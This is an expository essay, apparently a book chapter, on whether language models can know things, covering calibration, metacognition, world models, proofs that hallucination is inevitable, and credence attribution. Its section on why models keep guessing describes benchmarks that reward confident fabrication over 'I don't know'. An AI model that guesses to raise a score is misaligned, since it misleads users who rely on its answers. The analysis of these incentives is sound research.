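Quattrociocchi and colleagues divide human judgment into seven stages, compare each with a stage in a language model's processing, and find a "fault line" at every one.

| Difference | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception, the body and social life | Start from text |
| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions in a situation | Cut text into tokens |
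| Experience | Remember events and have an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds | Have statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can suspend judgment | Have no such monitor and always produce an output |
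| Value | Have values and bear the consequences of mistakes | Predict text with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences are real but have little obvious bearing on knowledge. Lacking moral values doesn't obviously stop an ant from knowing things, and a clerk can know what is in the files without caring about them. Cutting text into tokens is only a model's first step, as seeing letters is for a reader.

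The differences in grounding and experience have narrowed. Many models now accept images, sound and video, and some systems have an external memory of earlier events. Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that a model which receives processed images still doesn't explore the world with a body. They grant that models have become better at recognising sarcasm in text, though they are usually worse at it than people.

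Their evidence on causality is that models did much worse when asked about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. Newer successes don't necessarily undermine this evidence. For example, the forecasting model that Turtel and colleagues trained in 2026 beat a forecaster who always gave the average frequency, but it could have done so by using correlations in the news.

### Metacognition

The difference that matters most for calibration is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. People notice when they are unsure, and can then look something up or decline to answer. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, even young children can acknowledge that they don't know something, whereas language models have no internal monitor for uncertainty or error and must predict even where a person could withhold judgment. A model that writes "I'm not sure" has produced a likely phrase without reporting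 anything about itself.

A model must produce tokens, but it can produce "I don't know". In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tested a small, ordinary language model on questions with retrieved documents, and it declined to answer 10% to 13% of them. This shows that models can abstain, but not that they abstain on the right questions.

The claim that models have no internal signal of uncertainty conflicts with older evidence. Kadavath and colleagues found such a signal in 2022 with their P(IK) classifier, and it was partly specific to the model. After RLCR training, a model's expressions of doubt were still only words, but they carried information about its errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence also affects what models do.

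A weaker version of the criticism still holds. Without the calibration reward, the model's stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, so a network may contain information that the model's statements don't reflect. Also, none of these results shows a separate part of the network that supervises the rest, whereas human brains have systems for detecting conflict and error, as Quattrociocchi and colleagues note. But if metacognition is an ability rather than a component, language models have some of it, and training can improve it.

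### Do models confuse belief with fact?

Mirac Suzgun and colleagues provided some of the best-known evidence for the critics in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). They gave models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just said they believe it. But models were less accurate when X was false. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 98.2% to 64.4%. A system that can't separate what someone believes from what is true seems poorly equipped to examine its own beliefs.

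In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the test on ten open-weight models, using 500 true statements, 500 false ones and 18 ways of expressing a belief. The models were more accurate on true statements than on false ones by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on the false statements.

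Nguyen and Salim suspected that the models were judging whether X was true instead of answering the question they were given. To test this, they added an instruction that either required or forbade checking the facts. The table gives average accuracy on false statements.

| Wording | No instruction | Checking required | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
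| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. In a sample of responses, 42.9% mainly checked the facts. When the statement was false, 25.1% of those responses reached the right answer, compared with 75.8% of the others. Nguyen and Salim also reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the statement while it answered. Its accuracy about beliefs in false statements rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether the same statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The intervention had smaller, mixed or no effects in the other models.

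Much of the original failure therefore seems to come from misunderstanding an odd question. A person who says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" may well seem to want X checked. But even when told not to check, the models answered wrongly for about a fifth of the false statements under most wordings, so they don't reliably distinguish belief from fact. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

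A model that failed the test completely might still know things. Young children who can't yet attribute false beliefs to other people still know where their toys are. The test is more relevant to reflective knowledge, which requires some grasp of how reliable one's own beliefs are.

### Epistemia

Quattrociocchi and colleagues worry most about a condition they call "Epistemia", in which plausible language replaces evaluation and people feel they have an answer that neither they nor the model has judged. They distinguish it from automation bias, which is excessive trust in a machine's recommendations, because the concept of automation bias assumes that the machine could in principle deserve trust as a judge, and they think a language model can't.

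Epistemia doesn't depend on error rates. Suppose a doctor asks a model for the usual dose of a drug, gets the right figure with a calibrated confidence of 95%, and uses it without checking. On this account, something has still gone wrong, because no one has evaluated the answer. A reader who takes a date from an encyclopedia doesn't check it either, but an editor may have. The doctor knows roughly how often the model's 95% answers are wrong, but for this particular answer is in much the same position as the lottery ticket holder.

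Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues, instruments and institutions with a network that lacks the search tools, interfaces and human reviewers that surround it in use, and some of the gap comes from that setup. People on their own often misjudge how confident they should be or mistake correlation for cause, and science is reliable largely because it has written records, replication and critics.

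Cabitza and Colombo imagine two clinicians who use the same language model. One asks it directly. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary, shows where sources conflict, and requires the clinician to sign off each claim before it enters a patient's record. Only the second clinician can trace a claim to its source and challenge it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard retrieval, tools and external memory as "partial mitigations rather than epistemic solutions", but Cabitza and Colombo think such additions can change how much the practice as a whole deserves trust.

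This is a good objection to the demand that all checking take place inside the knower, but it doesn't show that the language model is a knower. Cabitza and Colombo say that a telescope does not perceive, though astronomers learn a great deal by using one, and they give models a similar role. They disagree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues mainly about where to look for knowledge, and so about what needs rebuilding. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves recommend better tests, governance and education rather than a new kind of network, so designs for one have to come from other sources.

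### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, left to found AMI Labs, which builds world models. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). According to *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026), the next breakthrough will come from systems that can understand, predict and act in the physical world rather than from ever-larger language models. At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun argued that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

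His best-known argument compares how much data a language model and a young child take in. The Vietnamese article *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives the figures. A large language model may train on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes of visual data a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. The child has therefore taken in more data than the model, and that data shows how things move and what happens when someone pushes them.

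Bytes are a poor measure of information, since one second of a child's view looks much like the next. A defender can reply that this repetition lets a child discover regularities. But the comparison supports changing the data more directly than changing the architecture, because developers can also train the type of network used for language on video.

LeCun's case for a new architecture rests more on what a system should predict. AMI Labs uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns a video frame into a compact description. Another, the predictor, takes that description, together with an action in some versions, and predicts the description of a later frame. Training compares this prediction with the description of the real later frame. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as fluttering leaves. But an encoder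 that gave every frame the same description would make prediction trivial, so training has to prevent this. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in its predictor and picks one whose predicted result is close to the goal.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) at Meta tested this approach in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan how robot arms in two new laboratories should pick up and place objects. This is good evidence that such a system can predict some consequences of actions, but it isn't evidence about most of the facts people ask chatbots for. For example, a system couldn't learn that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 just by watching ships, and almost everyone who knows the date learned it from what others said or wrote.

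### Are there world models inside language models?

If language models already build world models from text, the case for a new architecture is weaker. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues (2023) looked for a world model in a small network of the type used for language, which they trained on records of the board game Othello. The network saw only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves almost perfectly. They then trained a simple classifier to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The classifier was wrong less than 2% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time when reading an untrained network.

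Such a classifier might find information that the network never uses. To check this, the researchers changed the network's internal activity to represent a different board, and its predictions shifted to moves legal on that board. This worked even for positions that could not occur in a real game. The network still drew tokens one at a time, but it computed their probabilities from something like a board.

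*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason not to generalise from this. The researchers trained similar networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always gave valid directions, but the street map reconstructed from their answers contained impossible streets and flyovers. In one test, closing about 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

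Networks trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on efficient routes. Together, the two studies suggest that this type of network can form a world model but may also succeed without a coherent one, and that the training data affect which happens. Both studies used small networks trained for one task, so they don't establish how much of the world the largest language models represent. But they undermine the claim that a system that predicts tokens can't also model the things those tokens refer to.

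### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, has proposed a system meant to explain the world rather than imitate what people write. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call it a Scientist AI. One component, which they call a world model, generates theories that could explain the data. Another answers questions using those theories. Both represent uncertainty explicitly, and the system is not meant to have goals of its own. In simplified form, its probability for an answer would be

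P(answer | data) = Σ P(answer | theory) × P(theory | data),

where the sum runs over all the theories. If several theories explain the data well but disagree about the answer, the system should be unsure.

The ten web pages that agree on the date of a battle show how this differs from predicting text. Suppose the system starts by assigning equal probability to the pages having copied one another and to their being independent. It also assigns equal probability to the date they give and to a single rival date. Any original source has an 80% chance of being right.

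| Explanation | Chance that all ten pages give this date | Probability after seeing the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Date right, pages independent | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 | 9.7% |
| Date right, pages copied | 0.8 | 72.2% |
| Date wrong, pages independent | 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001 | almost 0% |
| Date wrong, pages copied | 0.2 | 18.1% |

The system would give the date a probability of about 82%, although a good predictor of the next page would almost certainly write it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues seem to want this, since the system weighs a sentence as evidence instead of just continuing it.

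Real questions have too many possible theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the calculation. Those networks could also make mistakes, and much of the difference from a language model would then be in the training objective. The 2025 paper is a research plan, and Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to carry it out. In 2026 the work still appears to have produced no finished system to compare with a leading language model.

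### Models that have to read the evidence

Another way to make answers depend on evidence is to stop a model from remembering facts. Cohen and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. A model trained on such text can learn how sentences about gardens and cities work without learning that the garden Koraku-en is in Okayama. To answer a question about the garden, the model has to read a document in which a separate program has replaced both names with labels. The program then turns the label in the model's answer back into a name.

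They trained pairs of small models (135 million to 3 billion parameters) on the same text with and without names. The table shows results for a 1.7-billion-parameter pair trained on 10 billion tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from memory on a test of facts | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on that test with a supporting passage | 36.6% | 42.4% |
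| Score on search questions with retrieved documents | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| Share of those questions declined | 11% | 19% |
| ECE with supporting passages | 0.115 | 0.083 |
| Brier score with supporting passages | 0.205 | 0.179 |
| AUROC with supporting passages | 0.756 | 0.795 |

The model trained without names stores almost no knowledge, but it has better confidence scores when the relevant text is supplied. When Cohen and colleagues gave the models the option of searching Wikipedia, it also searched more often and gave fewer unsupported answers. They fine-tuned every model for each test, and the models were tiny by commercial standards, so the advantage may not carry over to large ones.

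The network is of the usual type, and Cohen and colleagues say the method needs no architectural change. The success therefore counts in favour of better training, although the complete system needs an extra program to hide and restore names.

The design also makes the system dependent on its documents. If a document wrongly puts Koraku-en in Kyoto, a model that sees only labels has no memory to check the claim against, whereas an ordinary model might detect the error. Hila expects a student to evaluate the reliability of a textbook, which would be hard for a reader with no background knowledge.

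### Uncertainty about a network's weights

A trained network normally has one fixed set of weights, but other sets might have fitted the training data almost as well. Bayesian methods assign probabilities to many possible sets, run the network with a sample of them, and treat disagreement among the outputs as uncertainty. Doing this exactly is infeasible for large networks.

Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, approximate the calculation after training. They vary the weights only in a few combinations, called directions, to which the network's error is most sensitive. The variance they allow in each direction is

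variance = 1 / (βλ + 1/σ₀²),

where λ measures how sharply the error rises in that direction, σ₀² is the variance allowed before seeing any data, and β is the weight given to the data. In standard Bayesian inference β grows with the number of data points. With λ and σ₀² both 1, and noise with a variance of 1, a thousand data points reduce the variance to 1/1001, or about 0.001. Edeling and Coveney also tried a version in which β doesn't grow, which leaves the variance at 0.5.

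Edeling and Coveney's version worked better on two problems where the network predicted a number. In one, a network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Varying three directions was enough for the network's 90% intervals to contain at least 90% of held-out measurements. The standard version's intervals contained only about 60%, even with 50 directions. Edeling and Coveney partly ensured this result by adding directions until their intervals covered enough of those same measurements. The variance in their version also doesn't shrink simply because there are more data, so it's hard to interpret the intervals as the degree of uncertainty the evidence supports.

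The most chatbot-like model they tested was a network with 1.6 million weights that writes molecules as strings of characters. With its original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. Their method reduced this to 6,863 with one direction and 4,435 with three, while the standard version made almost no difference. They had not expected better predictions because the network was already reasonably calibrated on single tokens. They leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Other researchers are trying to make such methods practical for larger networks. For example, Flynn, Jantre and colleagues compress the weights first to save memory (*Compressed Active Subspaces for Scalable Bayesian Inference*, 2026).

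Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, says in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that Edeling and Coveney's method can detect fabrications in a chatbot. Even if it could, it would probably miss errors that the training text repeats consistently. In the case of the battle, every plausible set of weights might produce the date that nine pages had copied from the tenth, so the network's uncertainty about the date would appear low.

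## Whether a calibrated language model must make things up

Quattrociocchi and colleagues believe that fabrication is part of a language model's design, in which case better training can reduce it but not remove it. If the cause is instead training that rewards guesses, a different reward might be enough to stop it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model will fabricate certain kinds of facts at a predictable rate, even if everything in its training text is true. This does not establish the first view, because Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in an unusual sense and say that their result does not make fabrication inevitable.

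### Two senses of "calibrated"

Calibration usually means that confidence matches accuracy. Kalai and Vempala's definition instead compares how often a model produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in the kind of text the model learned from, regardless of the model's stated confidence. This can be called distributional calibration.

Let g(y) be the probability that the model generates the statement y, and put all statements with the same probability into one group B. The model has distributional calibration if, for every statement y,

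g(y) = p(B) / |B|,

where p(B) is the group's total probability in natural text and |B| is the number of statements in it. For example, if a model generates each of 1,000 statements with a probability of one in a million, those statements must together make up a thousandth of natural text. Some can be more common than others, because only the average has to match. A "statement" here is a piece of information in any wording. Kalai and Vempala avoid counting tokens because older programs that predicted each word from the previous two were well calibrated on tokens and still wrote gibberish.

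Training pushes base models towards distributional calibration. If a model gave too little probability to a group of statements, raising that probability would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* for a weaker condition, which requires a match at only one level of probability.

Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person whom a model has never read about. One model picks a date at random and correctly gives its confidence as 1/365. Its stated confidence is calibrated, but its answer is almost certainly wrong. Another model gives a date, with full confidence, only when it has memorised the right one, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Its stated confidence is also calibrated, and it never fabricates. However, it lacks distributional calibration, since natural text about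 a person's birthday usually gives the date. The theorem therefore doesn't show that calibrated confidence conflicts with telling the truth.

### Facts with no pattern

The theorem is about arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday because of the good reviews. Someone who missed that post couldn't work this out from other posts. Birthdays are also arbitrary, but arithmetic is not, because a model can learn the rule that makes 572 less than 120,523. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to fabricate facts that follow a rule.

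They assume that the training text is a random sample of true statements, that false statements of the same kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true. The question is then how much of the truth is missing from the training text.

According to the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement will be new is roughly the share of statements so far that have occurred exactly once. For example, if half of a million posts about lunches each describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a post removed at random has a 50% chance of describing a lunch that appears nowhere in the rest. A fresh post from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so it also has about a 50% chance of describing a new lunch.

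The lower bound on fabrication follows in four steps:

1. About half of all true posts describe lunches that are missing from the training text.
2. A model with distributional calibration must therefore give at least about half of its probability to missing lunches. It may give some seen and unseen lunches the same probability, but that only helps the unseen ones, which are far more numerous.
3. The model cannot tell which of the missing lunches really happened, and almost none of them did.
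4. So about half of what it writes about lunches is false.

The exact result includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

fabrication rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training statements and miscalibration measures the departure from distributional calibration on a scale from 0 to 1. If there are a million false lunches for every true one, the bound in the example is 0.5 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 0.49, minus any miscalibration. A model that only repeated its training text would give no probability to the missing half. Its miscalibration would be about 0.5, which brings the bound down to nothing, as it should, because such a model never fabricates.

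The bound depends on the number of facts that occur once in the text because that number indicates how many other facts the text never mentions. The bound is not a claim about the facts that occur once, all of which a model may have memorised.

Training on more text of the same kind may not reduce fabrication much. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections, the share of items that occur once stays about the same as the collection grows. The theorem doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of fabrication, because most publications appear in many places and few should be missing from the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors may instead come from a network's limited capacity, and that looking references up in a database could help even if the database contained only the training text.

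### Writing and judging

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general bound by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If E is the number of possible errors, an item counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and as an "error" otherwise. They prove that

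error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements and δ is the model's miscalibration at that threshold.

The proof mainly concerns valid statements that the model gives a probability below 1/E, and so misclassifies. Statements below this threshold have some total probability in natural text, and a calibrated model must give them about the same total. The few valid statements among them each receive very little probability, so most of the total must go to errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements make up only half of the test.

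Suppose 20% of the birthdays people mention are missing from the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern the model can learn, so it can do no better than chance at recognising the missing ones. This adds about 10 percentage points to its error rate on the test, and therefore about 20 points to its error rate in writing.

Kalai and Vempala's original bound is too loose for this case. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term alone subtracts 300/364, or 0.82. The later paper has a theorem for such facts that instead subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If 20 million of 100 million examples each contain the only mention of some person's birthday, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 0.18, minus any miscalibration. The theorem also allows the training text to include "I don't know". A calibrated model can abstain as often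 as that answer appears in the text, but it still has to guess the rest of the time.

None of this depends on producing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues note that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and they trace the errors to the goal of matching the distribution of text. The same bound would apply to a very different kind of network with the same goal. This counts against Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view that fabrication comes from sampling tokens, but it supports their claim that scale alone won't remove fabrication.

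Some other errors come from the type of model. A program that predicts each word from only the previous two cannot tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so it will be wrong at least half the time when both are equally common. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. This suggests that extra reasoning can make up for a network's difficulty in identifying letters inside tokens.

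### Does giving up calibration help?

A model could avoid the bound by abandoning distributional calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that this is not enough to prevent fabrication. They use "innovation" to mean the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training text. Suppose innovation is 0.3 and each new statement has the same one-in-a-million chance of being true. The expected fabrication rate is then 0.3 × 0.999999, regardless of the model's calibration. A model trained on error-free text can avoid fabrication only by never producing anything new.

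Das and Srivastava also prove that more data alone cannot eliminate fabrication while a model continues to innovate. Kalai and Vempala had shown this only with an extra assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Without that assumption, their bound weakened as the training text grew, so a large enough collection might still have eliminated fabrication.

But the framework defines a fact oddly, as any statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore count as fabricating if it wrote something true that Wikipedia omits. The framework also assumes that all new statements are equally likely to be true, which excludes reasoning. The product of two eight-digit numbers may be new, for example, but a model that has learned long multiplication doesn't have to guess it.

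Das and Srivastava themselves cite a more encouraging result. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a learner that sees only valid strings from an unknown formal language, with no feedback about errors, can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. But Kalai and colleagues cite later work which found that, for many classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

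### Why models keep guessing

Developers could use later training to teach a model to abstain, but this can fail. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep making things up because of the way developers test them. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. One abstains on the other 40, while the other guesses and gets four of them right. A test that counts only right answers gives the first model 60 and the second 64, so a developer who selects models for high scores will favour guessing.

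In 2025, Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests programming, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from dozens of fields. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention might get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

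They propose that test instructions should state a confidence threshold t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the effect on an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

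| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

With the threshold at 0.75, the honest model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 64 − 36 × 3 = −44. (The paper gives the penalty at this threshold as 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

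Some school examinations and specialised tests of fabrication already penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty in the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests will not outweigh the many that reward guessing. They also want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a model can adjust to it. A single threshold reveals little about a model's confidence, since a model should answer at a threshold of 75% if its confidence is 76% or 99%. Testers could learn more by repeating the questions at several thresholds and checking whether the model abstains when it should.

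Kalai and colleagues did not test whether their scoring would reduce fabrication. The RLCR experiments indirectly support the idea that it would, because they show that a different reward can change a model's stated confidence, but they did not include training models to abstain.

### Proofs from the limits of computation

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much stronger claim that no language model can be free of fabrication, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts.

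In an imagined world, every question has one correct answer, given by a function f that some computer program could calculate. A model learns from examples of questions with their correct answers. It "hallucinates" if, however many examples it has seen, it still answers at least one question differently from f.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It lists all the models in some class as model 0, 1, 2 and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and lists all possible questions in the same way. It then defines the correct answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's, and so on down the list. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question instead has to differ from the answers of all the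 models up to that point in the list, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

Xu and colleagues fix the models first and then choose the facts. Their proof shows that for every model there is a possible world in which that model makes mistakes. It does not show that every model must make mistakes about birthdays or gardens in the actual world. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list more natural problems that present models fail to solve. One is to write out every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of strings doubles each time n increases by one, so the task soon exceeds what any practical model can do.

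Such failures come from limits on calculation and have little bearing on whether a system knows simpler things. If a computer could in principle reproduce what a brain does, the proof would also apply to people, but it would not show that people know nothing.

Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, although "I don't know" would count as a mismatch with f under their formal definition. They also say their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a system that receives information about f in other ways, such as from a database. A finite database would not cover every question, so such a system might have to abstain on the rest.

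A model can make infinitely many errors in theory but hardly any in practice. If it were wrong only about questions more than a million words long, it would have infinitely many errors, but its users would probably never see one. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki and colleagues argue that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with language models. Researchers on the other side have continued to look for stronger arguments, for example in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025).

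### Abstention and knowledge

The statistical results are more relevant to everyday questions, and they apply to systems that produce arbitrary facts they have not read, such as a base model that always answers. They don't apply to a simple program Kalai and colleagues describe, which has a table of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound also doesn't apply to a particular birthday if a chatbot finds the date in a reliable document. If the search fails, the chatbot has to abstain, but right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing.

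A system needs good discrimination as well as calibration to abstain when it should. With a threshold of 0.75, System A would never assert anything, while System B would assert its 600 confident statements and still be wrong about 30 of them.

A program that always replied "I don't know" would make no mistakes and know nothing, but abstaining from some questions can strengthen the case that a model's other answers are knowledge. Suppose that a model has memorised 80% of the birthdays people ask about and guesses the others. If it starts to abstain instead of guessing, the share of its answers that are right rises from about 80% to almost 100%. Whether it has gained knowledge is another case of the generality problem. A reliabilist who treats remembering and guessing as a single process should say that the model now knows birthdays it didn't know before, although the dates stored in the network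 are the same. One who treats them as separate processes should say that it knew those birthdays all along.

"I don't know" might also express some knowledge. If a model abstains because it lacks the date, it shows some of the awareness that reflective knowledge requires. However, it may only have learned to abstain when a name looks obscure. A model could also give a less specific answer instead of abstaining or guessing. Kalai and colleagues mention "Sometime in autumn", which a system could know to be true without knowing the date.

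Even a very high threshold would not limit a system to saying what it knows. At t = 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. The lottery ticket holder, who is 99.9% sure that the ticket lost, would still expect to score 0.999 − 0.001 × 99, or 0.90, by saying so, which is better than abstaining. Yet most people would deny that the holder knows the ticket lost.

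## Whether a language model's confidence expresses a belief

The argument from calibration to knowledge assumed that a confidence of 95% counts as belief, which most accounts of knowledge require. The holder of a lottery ticket is confident that the ticket lost, even though they may not know it, but a language model may not be confident in this sense at all. If no state of the model corresponds to that figure, even a perfectly calibrated model fails the belief requirement. Only someone who thinks, as Radford did, that knowledge doesn't need belief could still say that the model knows things.

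### Ascribing credences to models

Researchers often write that a model is "75% confident" of something. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims. Their semantic claim is that researchers generally mean such statements literally. Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences (degrees of belief), although the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them.

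There are two alternatives to the semantic claim. "The model is 75% confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*" could be shorthand for a claim about which token comes next, though the sentence is about a film rather than tokens. Or it could describe a useful number that engineers have extracted from the model, without implying that the model is confident of anything. Keeling and Street reply that the researchers who develop these methods mostly want honest models, and that some of them warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if the model's own confidence is different from the extracted number. This is good evidence that researchers mean these statements literally, but the statements could still be false, just as astrologers' literal claims about the influence of Mars are false.

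The best argument that language models have credences, or degrees of belief, is that credences would explain what the models can do. A model that receives directions through an imaginary building can afterwards describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead rely on statistical patterns in text. Researchers can also predict from a network's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not amount to belief. If a network tended to want true statements to be true, its activity would carry the same information. Even if a network did have states that resembled beliefs, they might be all-or-nothing, and so not credences.

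The epistemic claim concerns the three places to read a model's confidence. A single stated figure depends partly on chance, because the model samples its tokens at random. Repeating the question helps, but the results then depend on the temperature, which the user sets. If a model gives "1869" a probability of 0.8 and "1867" a probability of 0.2, it will answer 1869 about 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, 94% at 0.5 and 67% at 2. The model is the same in each case, so these shares can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and letting the model draw from all its tokens.

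Token probabilities are also hard to interpret as credences, because a credence is about a proposition and a token is a piece of text. A model asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* might put 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably". A researcher could add the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", and divide by the total for all the yes and no answers. But "probably" also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious rule for combining its probability with that of "Yes" into one credence. The probabilities also shift when the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

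Random variation in single reports matters little if the reports cluster, just as a bathroom scale that wavers by a few hundred grams still measures weight. The harder problem is explaining why the centre of the cluster should be a credence at all. A model may answer "1869" in nine runs out of ten because it is 90% confident of the date, or because nine writers in ten give that date and it has learned to write as they do. Keeling and Street conclude that nobody has yet described a mechanism that would make answer frequencies reflect credences.

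### Belief and consciousness

A model could have credences without feeling confident. Keeling and Street need to assume only that a credence is defined by its role in a system and that a computer's states can play that role. Someone can accept this for credences but reject it for pain or the taste of coffee, and so consistently hold that a model has credences but is not conscious. Paul's instrumental belief also requires no feeling of conviction.

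Ordinary talk about belief gives some support to separating belief from consciousness. A person in dreamless sleep still believes that the Suez Canal is in Egypt. But that person can wake up and consciously judge that it is, and a philosopher who thinks beliefs are dispositions to make conscious judgments will deny that a system that is never conscious has any. Tests of belief in language models can't settle this dispute. They measure how a model's confidence figures and internal states relate to facts, to one another and to its behaviour, and a model could do well on all of them without having any experiences.

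### Four conditions for a belief

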